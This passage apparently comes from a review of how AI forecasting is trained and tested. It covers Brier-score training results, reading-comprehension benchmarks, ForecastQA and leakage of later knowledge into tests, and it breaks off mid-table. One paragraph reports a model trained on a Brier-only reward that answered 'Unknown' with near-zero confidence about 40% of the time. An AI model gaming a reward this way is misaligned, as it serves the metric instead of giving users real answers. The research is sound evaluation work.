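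On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than always predicting 50%, to 0.179. Its average calibration gap fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

Much of this gain may come from better calibration. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) compared the trained model with a corrected version of the original Qwen3-32B. They replaced each probability the original model gave with how often its forecasts at that level had come true on earlier questions. On 1,614 later questions, the trained and corrected models both scored 0.137, while the original scored 0.158. The correction never reverses the order in which the original model ranks two events, so it adds no understanding of the events. The trained model was slightly better at ranking events by likelihood.

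Neither improvement carried over to questions from Kalshi, where the original model scored 0.238, the corrected one 0.244 and the trained one 0.258. An adjustment that suits one set of questions can be wrong for another, for example because the base rate differs.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trains GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, on 7,076 questions with the Brier score as the reward, and estimates how much each source contributes to the gain. The model's score improved from 0.186 to 0.165. Correcting probabilities that were systematically too high or too low accounted for a reduction of about 5.8%, better information about which events would happen for 3.7%, and less random variation between answers for 0.4%. When the reward was a logarithmic score, better information accounted for only 1.3%. These are estimates from a statistical model, but they suggest that training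 improved more than calibration.

The merger results are harder to interpret. Jajal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on past deals, using reports that another model had written with hindsight. Its Brier score, weighted so that failed deals counted as much as successful ones, improved from 0.201 to 0.151. A 0.050 drop in the score's calibration component accounts for the whole improvement. The model's ability to separate successful deals from failed ones hardly changed, though the team warns that its measure of this ability is coarse. But applying a fixed correction to GPT-4o's probabilities, without fine-tuning, lowered the score only to 0.186, so fine-tuning did something that such a correction could not.

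Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training a model with a reward only for correct answers makes its calibration worse, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports the same problem in forecasting, on questions that ask for a name or place. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Rewarding both accuracy and the Brier score reduced this to about 4% and gave the best results. The trained model named the right answer more often, which better calibration alone could not achieve.

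Training can also improve the search for evidence. In most of these experiments, researchers gave the model its articles. Ye, Zhang and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for articles itself and to forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. On 230 later events, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score, summed over all answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The team then had one model forecast from articles another had found, and concluded that the trained model was better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

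Forecasts can improve without better written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version of their trained forecaster answer without reasoning first. On 67% of questions, it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of wrong immediate answers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found something similar for forecasts about scientific hypotheses. Before training, a version of Qwen3 that reasoned did better than one that didn't, but the difference disappeared after training.

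## Why reading-comprehension tests miss these abilities

Forecasts can improve without better reasoning, so a researcher may want to test the reasoning separately. Several reading-comprehension tests ask about the order of events or their causes, but a reader can answer their questions from the passage or common sense. Neither is enough to determine on 11 March whether the dock strike will end by the 31st.

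### From finding words to judging what is plausible

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, has more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. Each answer is a run of words in the passage, so the model only has to mark where it starts and ends. For example, one question asks which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree. A right answer shows that the model found the words that match the question. In their survey *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) point out that this format limits the questions to those that the text answers directly.

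BERT passed the human score on SQuAD in 2018, but training on SQuAD had not taught it to order events. In *TORQUE*, Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested two versions of BERT trained on SQuAD data. Given a passage about snow, floods and a woman trapped in a landslide, one version answered "a landslide" to each of three questions about what happened before, during and after she was trapped.

Their own dataset, TORQUE, tests this ability. It has 3,200 passages, each with two consecutive sentences from a news article, and 21,200 questions that crowd workers wrote about them. To answer a question, the model has to mark every event in the passage that fits, and there may be several or none.

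A model can sometimes guess the answer to such a question. If a passage mentions only that a man ate his breakfast and went out, "went" is the only possible answer to "What happened after he ate his breakfast?" The crowd workers therefore wrote contrast questions, which change a few words of an existing question so that its answer changes. If the question becomes "What happened before he ate his breakfast?", the model should mark nothing. About half of the 21,200 questions are modified versions of another question.

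The best of the four models that Ning and colleagues fine-tuned on TORQUE was RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT:

| | Exact match | F1 | Consistent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 51.1% | 75.2% | 34.5% |
| People | 84.5% | 95.3% | 82.5% |

Exact match is the share of questions on which the model marked all the right events and no others, while F1 gives partial credit. The last column is the share of groups of contrasting questions in which F1 was at least 80% on every question. The model trailed people by about 30 points on exact match and by more in the last column. The human scores come from one member of the team, who answered 100 questions. RoBERTa-large did nearly as well with half the training data, so a bigger dataset might not have helped much.

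Every passage also comes with three standard questions, about which events had already happened, which were ongoing and which were "still in the future". The answers to the last question take the passage as true and count time from when it was written. For the report of 10 March, the right answer would include the shortages, even if the strike ended on 12 March and no shop ran short. The question therefore tests whether a model can tell from the wording that an event lay ahead of the writer, not whether it can forecast whether the event will happen.

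The same is true of many questions the crowd workers wrote. In a sample of 200, about one in ten were about something uncertain, such as what might happen after a fall in a share index. Even for these questions, the model has to find the answer among the events in the passage.

In *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) collected MC-TACO, a set of 1,893 questions about single sentences that do not state the answers. The questions cover how long events last, how often and when they happen, their usual order, and whether a state persists. One sentence quotes a company chairman on the benefits of a deal, and the question is how long the chairman spoke. Thirty minutes and one hour count as likely answers, while nine hours and twenty seconds count as unlikely.

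Four people judged each candidate answer, and the team kept it only if all four agreed. This makes the answer key reliable, but it removes the cases a forecaster has to deal with. Everyone would agree that a dock strike can last a week but not 300 years. The four would probably disagree about "more than 30 days", so the team would drop that answer. The best version of BERT judged every candidate correctly on 42.7% of the questions, compared with 75.8% for a person.

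The questions in *Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) are closer to forecasting, because many ask about likely causes and effects. The dataset has about 35,600 multiple-choice questions on passages from personal blogs. In one passage, the writer needs someone's help to get dressed every morning, and the question asks for a possible reason. The right answer is a physical disability, which the passage never mentions. Across the dataset, more than 83% of the right answers do not appear in the passages.

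Cosmos QA, a test built from personal blog posts, accepted a question if at least two of three people other than its writer picked the intended answer and all three judged the question sound. Nobody checked the answers against what actually happened to the bloggers, so a right answer shows only that a model agrees with most readers about what is plausible. The best model tested answered 68.4% of the questions correctly, and people answered 94% correctly.

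School exams also include questions about order and cause. Sun, Cheng and Qu (2018), in *Reading Comprehension with Graph-based Temporal-Casual Reasoning*, wrote a program to answer them and tested it on two existing datasets. The program turns the passage into a graph with arrows for "before" and "result". It makes a similar graph for the question combined with each possible answer, then looks for the answer whose graph best fits the passage. It rejects any fit that would reverse the order of two events or swap cause and effect. In one story, Susan hangs up balloons, her friends arrive, and she hugs them. If the question is what Susan did before her friends came, the program can rule out the hug, even though the story mentions it.

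One of the datasets, RACE, consists of English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. The program identified 133 of 1,436 middle-school test questions as about order or cause and answered 63 of them correctly. Two neural networks answered 58 and 50 correctly. Without the check on order and cause, the program still got 61 right, so most of its success came from matching events. It could not forecast how the dock strike would end, because it scores an answer by finding its events in the passage, and none of the four reports mentions an end to the strike.

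The dock-strike reports could supply questions in the style of each dataset:

| Dataset | Question | Right answer | What makes it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | In which month did the employers cut overtime pay? | February | The words of the report |
| TORQUE | What happened before the walkout? | The cut | The order of events in the report |
| MC-TACO | How long does it take to count the votes on an offer? | A few hours, not ten years | Agreement among four people |
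| Cosmos QA | What may happen if the port stays closed? | Shops may run short of goods | The choice of most readers |
| RACE | Why did the workers walk out? | Their employers had cut overtime pay | The cause given in the report |
| None (a forecasting question) | Will the strike end by 31 March? | Unknown on 11 March | What happens by 31 March |

### How newer models do

Scores on TORQUE have risen slowly. *Chaining Event Spans for Temporal Relation Grounding* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that combines its answers to several questions about the same event into a timeline, then uses the timeline to correct each answer. The model reached 52.8% exact match, less than two points above RoBERTa-large. GPT-3.5, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 30.9%. Strict scoring may account for part of that deficit, since a model that marks one extra word gets no credit for the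 question.

General-purpose models do better on MC-TACO. In *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025), GPT-4o reasoned step by step and judged every candidate answer correctly on 65.6% of the questions in a sample. That is below the 75.8% a person scored on a different sample in 2019.

Kim and Hwang also had the model write and answer an altered version of each question, for example with "before" in place of "after", and then reconsider its original answer. This barely changed GPT-4o's exact-match score on MC-TACO. But on another dataset, which groups questions that differ only in their wording about time, it reduced the share of groups in which GPT-4o got at least one question wrong from 20% to 8%.

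Models now score nearly as well as people on Cosmos QA. In 2021 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI reported a score of 91.8% for a model called Unicorn. Questions about timing have proved harder. *ETRQA* (2025), a test that extends earlier datasets on the timing of events, found that large Llama and Qwen models had some ability to reason about timing but did poorly on questions about duration and questions with several parts.

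None of these scores comes from a leading model of late 2026. The most recent evidence, the October study by Sakhawat and colleagues, comes mostly from small, cheap models. Even with Allen's thirteen relations merged into four, the best model's macro-F1 was only 0.496.

### What a perfect score would leave untested

A model could answer every question in these datasets correctly without doing most of what the dock-strike forecast requires. One reason is that the person who writes a reading question already knows the answer. Rogers and colleagues call such questions "probing", as opposed to questions from people who want to find something out. The forecast differs from a probing question because nobody knows on 11 March whether the strike will end by the deadline.

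The second version of SQuAD includes questions that can't be answered from the passage, but a model gets credit for recognising that they are unanswerable. For the dock strike, that response would be correct but useless, because a forecaster has to give a probability even though the outcome isn't in the reports. Jin and colleagues write that their forecasting questions don't come with enough evidence to be certain of the answer, although in one experiment they supplied the article containing it.

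In a reading test, someone has also selected the relevant text. An MC-TACO passage is one sentence of about 18 words, and a Cosmos QA passage has about 70 words. To forecast the strike, a model has to search the news and decide which reports are relevant. A search limited to March 2026 would miss the report of the 2024 vote.

Many passages come from writers who already knew the outcome. A blogger describing a bad week usually knows how it ended and mentions the details that explain it. Similarly, if the strike ended on 24 March, a newspaper article written afterwards would probably describe the meeting that produced the deal and skip the ones that achieved nothing. A model reading that article would be given facts already selected for their importance. A reporter writing on 11 March could not select them this way, because nobody could know yet whether the mediator would make any difference.

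These datasets also don't restrict models to knowledge from before a certain date. This does little harm when the passage contains the answer, but it matters when a question asks what happened next. *Analyzing Temporal Complex Events with Large Language Models* (2024) presents a test with four-option multiple-choice questions about news stories, including how they continued. Without any articles, GPT-3.5 chose the right answer more than half the time, which the paper attributes to leakage from the model's training data.

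The scoring doesn't reflect how confident a model is. A model that gives the right option a probability of 51% gets the same mark as one that gives it 99%. If those were forecasts that the strike would end by 31 March, and it did, their Brier scores would be 0.24 and 0.0001. *Chronocept* (2025), a study of how the truth of statements changes over time, notes that the labels "likely" and "unlikely" in MC-TACO only record whether an answer fits common expectations. They don't measure how likely a statement is to be true at a given time.

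Finally, the evidence for a forecast can go out of date within days, but the evidence in a reading test never does. If a TORQUE question asked which events were ongoing in the report of 2 March, the strike would be a right answer, and would still be right ten years later.

### Older tests that ask what comes next

In two well-known tests, the reader does have to choose an effect or ending that the text leaves out. COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), from 2011, has 1,000 questions. Each gives a sentence and two alternatives, and the reader picks the more plausible cause or effect. The Story Cloze Test, from 2016, gives four sentences of an everyday story and two possible endings to choose from. It resembles the narrative cloze, except that the missing event is always the ending.

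Both tests measure knowledge of what is typical. Suppose a COPA question were "The employers cut overtime pay. What happened as a result?", with the choices "The workers went on strike" and "The workers bought umbrellas". The right answer would be the strike, even though most pay cuts don't lead to one. A model only needs to rank the strike as more plausible, whether the probability of a strike is 3% or 60%.

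The Story Cloze Test also avoids stories that could reasonably end either way. People scored 100% on it, which would be impossible if it included many of them. A story about the dock strike might offer one ending in which the workers accept a deal and another in which they forget that they ever worked at a port. A forecaster would instead have to judge whether the workers will accept or reject the mediator's offer. Both of those endings make sense, so people would disagree about which was right.

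Models soon did well on these tests. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, after seeing a few worked examples, got 92% of COPA questions and 88% of Story Cloze questions right.

A high score on the Story Cloze test may not show that a model used the story. In 2017 Roy Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple program to choose between the two endings using only the length and wording of the endings. It was right about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Crowd workers had written a right and a wrong ending for each story, apparently in slightly different styles. Members of the original Story Cloze team later released a version with fewer of these clues.

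Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Cosmos QA by hiding parts of each question from BERT during both training and testing:

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the four answer options | 40.3% |
| Question and options | 55.9% |
| Passage and options | 64.5% |
| Passage, question and options | 67.1% |

Models given only the options scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so the options alone contained useful clues. Leaving out the question lowered accuracy by less than three points. Huang and colleagues explain that many questions fall into a few general kinds, such as what happened next, so a model can often guess the question from the passage and the options.

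### Whether forecasting still depends on these skills

A defender of reading tests could reply that they check whether a model understands past events, which is necessary but not sufficient for forecasting future ones. A model that placed the 2024 vote in the present strike would misjudge the talks, and a question about the order of events could expose the mistake. Jin and colleagues say that their forecasting questions require, among other things, understanding how events are related in time and cause.

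There is strong evidence that the skill reading-comprehension tests measure is not enough for forecasting. GPT-3 already did well on COPA and the Story Cloze Test, yet the later and stronger GPT-4 got only 51% of yes-or-no forecasting questions right when Koupaee and colleagues asked it directly. Two models could both get the order and causes of past events right, and so score equally on a reading test, but still give very different forecasts.

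It is less clear whether the skill is necessary. Forecasting the same base rate for every question, which requires no reading, beat all but one of the models on the 300 Kalshi questions. A model can therefore get a respectable average score without working out the order of any events. It needs the right order only when the forecast depends on it, as with the 2024 vote.

A low score on a reading test also doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill. GPT-3.5 may have lost points on TORQUE by marking too many words, and the models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested lost many points because of badly formatted grids.

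A small test on people gives no sign that ordering events is simply an easier step on the way to forecasting. Three people who checked a sample of questions from *Analyzing Temporal Complex Events with Large Language Models* got 71% of the 30 ordering questions right and 75% of the 24 forecasting questions. The difference means little with so few questions, and the forecasting questions may have had easier wrong options.

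Reading questions can still help explain a bad forecast. If a model gave the dock strike a very low chance of ending by 31 March, a tester could ask it when the workers rejected a mediator's offer. If it wrongly answered "in March 2026", the mistake was in its timeline. If it correctly answered "in May 2024", the tester would have to look at a later step, such as choosing the base rate.

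## ForecastQA, a reading test turned into a forecasting test

A question writer can turn a reading question into a forecasting question by hiding the passage that answers it. Jin and colleagues built ForecastQA this way, with 10,392 questions about events of 2019. Its final version came out in 2021.

### Hiding the article

ForecastQA draws on 509,776 English-language news articles from 21 sources, published between 2015 and 2019. Crowd workers read articles from 2019 and wrote yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about the events in them. A model may search only articles published before the question date, so it can't find the one the worker read.

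Suppose a newspaper reported on 24 March that the dock strike had ended that morning. ForecastQA dates each question to the last day it is still open, so this question would be dated 24 March, not 11 March. By the 23rd, reporters might know that the workers were voting on an offer. Many of the forecasts therefore cover only a short period, and the best evidence may be only a day old.

Crowd workers also checked that a reader could use earlier news to make a reasonable guess at the answer to each question, but could not be certain of it. They would reject "Will the mediator wear a blue tie on 20 March?" because no earlier report would help a reader guess, and "Will the employers have cut overtime pay by 31 March?" because the report of 2 March already gives the answer.

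### Which country would drop Japan

One question in the dataset is about which country would drop Japan as a trading partner. The answer is South Korea. In July 2019, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. On 2 August, Japan decided to take South Korea off a list of favoured trading partners, and South Korea's government said it would do the same to Japan. It put off the decision on 8 August, then announced it on the 12th.

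A forecaster on 11 August would have needed several of the steps that the dock strike requires. They had to put the reports in order, because reversing them would make it seem that Japan was retaliating against South Korea. They could infer from the cause of the dispute that South Korea was the country with a reason to act. At that point they had an announced plan and a delay, and governments don't carry out every plan they announce. "Drop" also needs interpreting, since South Korea didn't stop trading with Japan.

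The options make the task much easier. A forecaster who had read nothing since 2018 might still pick South Korea, because it has a long history of disputes with Japan. The wording also helps, because "Which country will drop Japan?" assumes that some country will. The uncertain part in early August was whether South Korea would go through with its plan, and the question reveals that.

Jin and colleagues labelled a sample of 100 questions by hand with the kinds of reasoning each one calls for. Some labels cover skills that any reading test needs, such as recognising that two phrases mean the same thing. Others cover common sense, arithmetic, causal relations, and inferring what will happen from what has happened before. Most questions received more than one label. The labels describe how a person would reason towards the answer, but a model may take a shortcut, as with the guess about South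 Korea.

### How BERT and people scored

The models were versions of BERT, fine-tuned on 8,210 of the questions and tested on 1,092 others. For each question, a search program that matches keywords picked ten earlier articles. These are the main results:

| What the answerer could use | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone (closed-book) | 57.6% | not tested |
| The retrieved articles | 60.1% | 71.2% |
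| Any article from before the question date, through a search engine | not tested | 79.4% |

Guessing would score roughly 40%, since about half the questions have two possible answers and the rest have four. So BERT did much better than chance without reading any news. Some of that margin comes from general knowledge. Some may come from the question writers' habits, which a model can learn from 8,210 examples, but the scores don't show how much comes from each.

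*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing for the second possibility by training a weak model on the questions and seeing how well it does using shortcuts. Closed-book BERT is close to such a test. Its accuracy was still rising as it trained on more questions, and Jin and colleagues extended the trend to estimate that the smaller version, BERT-base, would reach about 70% closed-book with 100,000 examples. That is higher than their best model scored with access to the news.

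The articles raised BERT's score by 2.5 points, or about 27 of the 1,092 questions. A gap that small could partly be chance.

### The same questions with the answer supplied

A low score on a forecasting test has at least two possible explanations. The outcomes may be hard to foresee, or the questions may be so badly written that nobody could answer them even afterwards. To tell these apart, Jin and colleagues gave BERT-base the article they had hidden, and then only the sentence in it that contains the evidence:

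| What BERT-base received | Accuracy | The equivalent for the dock strike |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 54.7% | "Will the dock strike end by 31 March?" |
| Question and hidden article | 76.9% | A full report from 24 March on the end of the strike |
| Question and evidence sentence | 84.4% | "Dockworkers returned to work this morning." |

This experiment changes only the text and keeps the questions and the type of model the same. Giving BERT-base the article removed about half of its errors, and giving it just the evidence sentence removed about two thirds. Most of the difficulty therefore came from not having the answer, and a smaller part from finding it in a long article. Ten articles from before the question date raised the best model's score by 2.5 points, while one article from after the event raised BERT-base's score by 22.

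Newer models show the same pattern. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) had GPT-4 and related models write a set of 31,510 questions, called Daily Oracle, from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. Most of the models they tested came close to 90% accuracy when given the article behind each question.

The gap of about 30 points between 54.7% and 84.4% can't be read as a measure of BERT's lack of forecasting skill, because some of it presumably comes from questions that no amount of reading could have settled on the question date. With a dataset of fair coin tosses, for example, a model would score 50% on the question alone and 100% with an article reporting the result, yet nobody can learn to forecast a fair coin. The human scores are the only indication of how much a better forecaster could have gained, so their reliability matters.

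### Order, dates and fifty mistakes

If BERT was reasoning about how events unfold, the timing of the articles should have mattered. Jin and colleagues tried changing the order of the articles and giving the model their publication dates in several ways, such as writing the date before the text or supplying it as a string of binary digits. Their best model was still the one that scored 60.1%. The articles as a whole had added little to the score, so there wasn't much for their order to improve.

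ForecastQA may contain few questions where a date matters as much as it does for the 2024 dock vote, or BERT may have been unable to use the dates it received. The accuracy figures fit either explanation.

They also sorted 50 of the mistakes by cause:

| Cause | Share of the 50 | A similar mistake about the dock strike |
|---|---|---|
| The search returned the wrong articles | 28% | Every report it finds is about the 2024 dispute |
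| The model misused relevant evidence | 24% | It reads the naming of a mediator as news of a deal |
| The model lacked common sense | 32% | It doesn't allow for the days that a vote takes |
| The model mishandled numbers | 8% | It can't work out how many days are left |

These make up 46 of the 50. The largest group, missing common sense, probably reflects BERT's limits more than the difficulty of forecasting. Later models do far better on plausibility tests such as COPA and Cosmos QA. In Jajal and colleagues' newer merger system, most of the worst errors came from missing or outdated context instead. Newer models are more likely to have learned that a vote takes time than to have information from a report they weren't given.

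Classifying a model's mistakes also leaves its correct answers unexamined, even though a model that misread every article would still get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

### Questions that need no forecast

Some questions passed the checks although they require no forecast. One asks for a tennis player's age, which anyone can work out from a date of birth. Another depends on knowing which animal lives on the Outer Banks, a chain of islands off North Carolina known for wild horses, which were there long before 2019. Both answers were already settled on the question date, although a date in the question makes each look like a forecast.

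Writing questions by machine hasn't removed the problem. Dai and colleagues had a model score every Daily Oracle question on seven criteria, including whether a reader could have answered it before the article came out. One of their sample questions is how many US states the total solar eclipse of 8 April 2024 would cross, but the answer, 15, could have been calculated years in advance.

In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) call ForecastQA's questions "often nonsensical or ambiguous" and blame the crowd workers' lack of forecasting experience. They say a high percentage of the questions have these faults but give no figure. Their examples include "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?" and a question about how many people "the Representative of an internet" will speak to.

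The question about volunteers asks what an article will contain, and the outcome it mentions was already three years in the past. Only someone looking at that article would think to ask it. The question would still pass the answerability experiment easily, because a model given the right sentence only has to match the words. So the 84.4% shows that a model can find the answers to most questions in the text, but not that the questions were sensible to ask beforehand.

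A subtler fault comes from how the questions were written. Workers based them on events they had read about, and the news seldom reports things that didn't happen, so the questions favour events that did. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes this bias in later datasets, where language models wrote the questions from news articles. Some of those questions combine so many uncertain details that a sensible forecaster would give them a very low probability, yet the answer is yes because the model copied the details from a report. Suppose a question asked whether the dockworkers would accept a 6% rise and a new overtime rota in a vote on 24 March. A forecaster who took it at face value would call this very unlikely, but one who knew how the dataset was made would answer yes.

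People wrote ForecastQA's questions, but they also worked from articles, so the same bias is likely. A model could then score better by recognising how a question was written, and fine-tuning gives it thousands of examples to learn this from. Dai and colleagues told their model to write one question with the answer yes and one with the answer no for each article. This balances the answers, but the questions still cover only events that somebody reported.

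Zou and colleagues took the 6,707 questions in their own dataset, Autocast, from three public forecasting tournaments rather than from news articles. In these tournaments, experienced forecasters write questions before anyone knows the outcome and specify what will count as yes. Half of the questions had not resolved when the dataset came out.

### Articles that made little difference

ForecastQA was designed to test forecasting from large amounts of news text. Reading ten articles rather than none raises the score by only 2.5 points, so a model can get nearly all of the best model's score without reading any. A comparison of two models on the dataset could therefore mostly reflect what each had already learned.

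The articles may have helped so little because the search missed the useful ones, as it did in 28% of the mistakes examined. BERT may also have been unable to combine what it read, or earlier news may have contained few clues. People scored 11 points higher than BERT with the same articles, which suggests that BERT failed to use some of the information in them. But people also bring their own knowledge, and without a closed-book score for them, it's impossible to say how much the articles contributed.

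Articles helped somewhat more on Autocast. A T5 model with 2.8 billion parameters answered 60.0% of true-or-false questions correctly without news and 65.4% with it. The smallest model, with 0.2 billion parameters, gained less than one percentage point, so the benefit seems to depend partly on the model. Dai and colleagues found that the age of the articles matters too. Mixtral-8x7B improved as they allowed it more recent news, and Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none. A small gain on ForecastQA is therefore weak evidence about how much articles could help a better model with a better search.

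Autocast also supports the view that skill at reading tests isn't enough for forecasting. UnifiedQA, a model trained on varied question-answering datasets, does well on many language tests. But without further training, its largest version got 54.9% of Autocast's true-or-false questions right, and its two smaller versions scored below 50%.

### People who already lived in the future

The human score is problematic as a measure of forecasting because the people who took the test had lived through the events of 2019. The BERT score doesn't have this problem, since Google released BERT in October 2018 and its original training could not have included those events.

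Seven people who had not written the questions answered a sample of 150. Jin and colleagues asked them not to use what they knew about later events, and to skip a question if they couldn't ignore that knowledge. On average they skipped 28.3% of the questions. That was probably the best available instruction, but it relies on people noticing what they know. Someone may have forgotten reading that South Korea dropped Japan and still find that option convincing. This kind of hindsight would raise the scores by an unknown amount.

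Skipping also changes the set of questions, because people are most likely to remember the biggest stories. The human scores therefore lean towards obscure events, while BERT's score covers every question. Obscure events could be harder or easier to forecast. The 71.2% and 79.4% are also majority votes, and several people voting together usually do better than one of them alone. The often-quoted gap of 19 points therefore compares a single model with a small group.

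Zou and colleagues call ForecastQA's human baseline of 79.4% unrealistic because people produced it after the fact. Their own dataset, Autocast, uses forecasts that tournament participants made at the time. The participants' last combined forecast before each question closed was right on 92.4% of true-or-false questions, but much of the uncertainty may have gone by then. This figure can't replace the 79.4% as an estimate of how well people would do on ForecastQA. It is still unknown how much of ForecastQA was foreseeable.

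### A test about 2019

People have since forgotten many of 2019's smaller stories, while any current model has been trained on text about them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* points out that any fixed forecasting dataset becomes less useful as people adopt models trained on text from after its dates.

Daily Oracle gives an idea of how much this matters, because its questions run from 2020 to 2024. These are closed-book scores on the multiple-choice questions:

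| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Questions from 2020 | Questions from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 51.6% |

The 2020 questions were about the past for both models, so those scores largely measure memory. The questions in ForecastQA are even older. Dai and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall well before a model's cutoff, probably because the training text contained less about recent months, and often fell faster after the cutoff.

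Even when given an article containing the answer, most of the models did worse on recent questions. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated language in the models. The models may instead have done better on older questions because they could remember the answers as well as read them in the article.

A model trained on text about 2019 can still score poorly. GPT-4 did little better than chance on the yes-or-no questions when Koupaee and colleagues asked it directly. A model may never have learned about a minor event, it may follow the supplied articles instead of what it learned in training, or the question may be too vague to match anything it learned. The effect of leakage therefore varies from question to question, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

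A high score from a current model on ForecastQA would therefore show very little about forecasting, and a low one could come from the wording. The dataset still supports a narrower finding about BERT-base, which answered little more than half the questions correctly but reached 84.4% when given the right sentence. Most of its failures therefore came from not having the answer rather than from being unable to understand it. Because this result compares the same questions with and without the text, it holds despite the odd questions and the doubtful human scores.

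The original BERT models' scores are also free of one kind of leakage, because their training ended before the events took place. A new model would avoid this leakage only if its developers trained it on nothing written after 2018.

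## Keeping later knowledge out of the test

Developers rarely retrain a model just to make an old test fair, so testers have to work with models that may have been trained on the outcomes of past events. Suppose a newspaper reports on 24 March 2026 that the dock strike has ended, and a developer later trains a model on that report. The model can then answer "Will the dock strike end by 31 March?" from memory. A tester can date the question 11 March and supply only the four reports, but the model may still answer yes because the outcome was in its training data, and the answer alone would look like a good forecast.

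### How later knowledge gets in

One way later knowledge can enter a test is through the model's training text, and it is hard to tell how recent a model's knowledge is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example from a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that there was no public record of one. When its instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

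A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, because nobody can train a model on text that doesn't exist yet. But companies add hidden instructions to their chatbots, and these can contain facts from after the cutoff. Claude's hidden instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

Later knowledge can also enter the test through search. Testers often tell a search engine to return only pages from before the question date, but later information can still get through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions using such date filters. On Google, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major later information, and searches for 41% returned a page that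 gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

Some of these pages had changed since they first appeared. A missile database from 2017, for example, included launches up to 2023. In other cases the article was old but the sidebar linked to recent news, or the page showed the wrong date for its last update. An omission can also reveal an outcome. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

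El Lahib and colleagues then had the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information, so those pages hardly helped. With the pages that leaked the most later information (fewer than five per question on average), the score improved to 0.108. A tester who hadn't checked the pages might have concluded that the model was good at using news. The effect would be smaller on a typical set of questions, because the team chose ones for which the search had found the answer.

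A search engine can reveal later knowledge even when every page it returns is old, because its ranking uses later data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. If the dock strike's mediator became well known for settling it, old profiles of the mediator could rise to the top of a search limited to early March. A plain keyword search avoids this but may find worse articles.

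The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose that in December 2026 a tester collects already resolved questions, and one of them is "Will the dock strike end by 31 March 2027?" The deadline hasn't passed, so the question can have resolved only if the strike has ended, and the answer must be yes. The original question, with its March 2026 deadline, doesn't have this problem, because by December either answer would be known.

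*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another could be inferred in this way. It recommends keeping a question only if the tester could have confirmed any of its possible answers by now.

That rule doesn't help with questions written from news reports, as in ForecastQA. These questions favour events that happened. One Daily Oracle question asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Hardly anyone would ask this before it happened. Even weak programs could use such clues to answer over 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions correctly.

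### Asking a model to ignore what it knows

The cheapest remedy would be to tell the model to reason as if it were still 11 March. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, tested this on three models from 2024. (The study began as a preprint, the source of the figures below, and became a conference paper in March 2026.) Each question comes with a pretended date, and the test measures how often later knowledge gets into the answer. There are four tasks:

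| Task | What the model has to do | What counts as leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Predict the share price of a large technology company a year after the pretended date | An answer within 3% of the real price |
| Surprise events | Give the exact date of an event, such as a shipwreck, that happened after the pretended date | The right date |
| Wikipedia facts | List facts about a topic that people knew by the pretended date | A fact that is in the latest version of the page but not in the version from that time |
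| Research papers | Name notable computer-science papers that had already come out | A paper that came out on or after the pretended date |

For share prices and surprise events, the team counted only cases where the model could recall the answer when asked directly, because otherwise it had no later knowledge to leak.

In the results, the first figure in each cell is the leakage rate when the model received only the pretended date. The second is the rate when the instructions also told it not to use later information:

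| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
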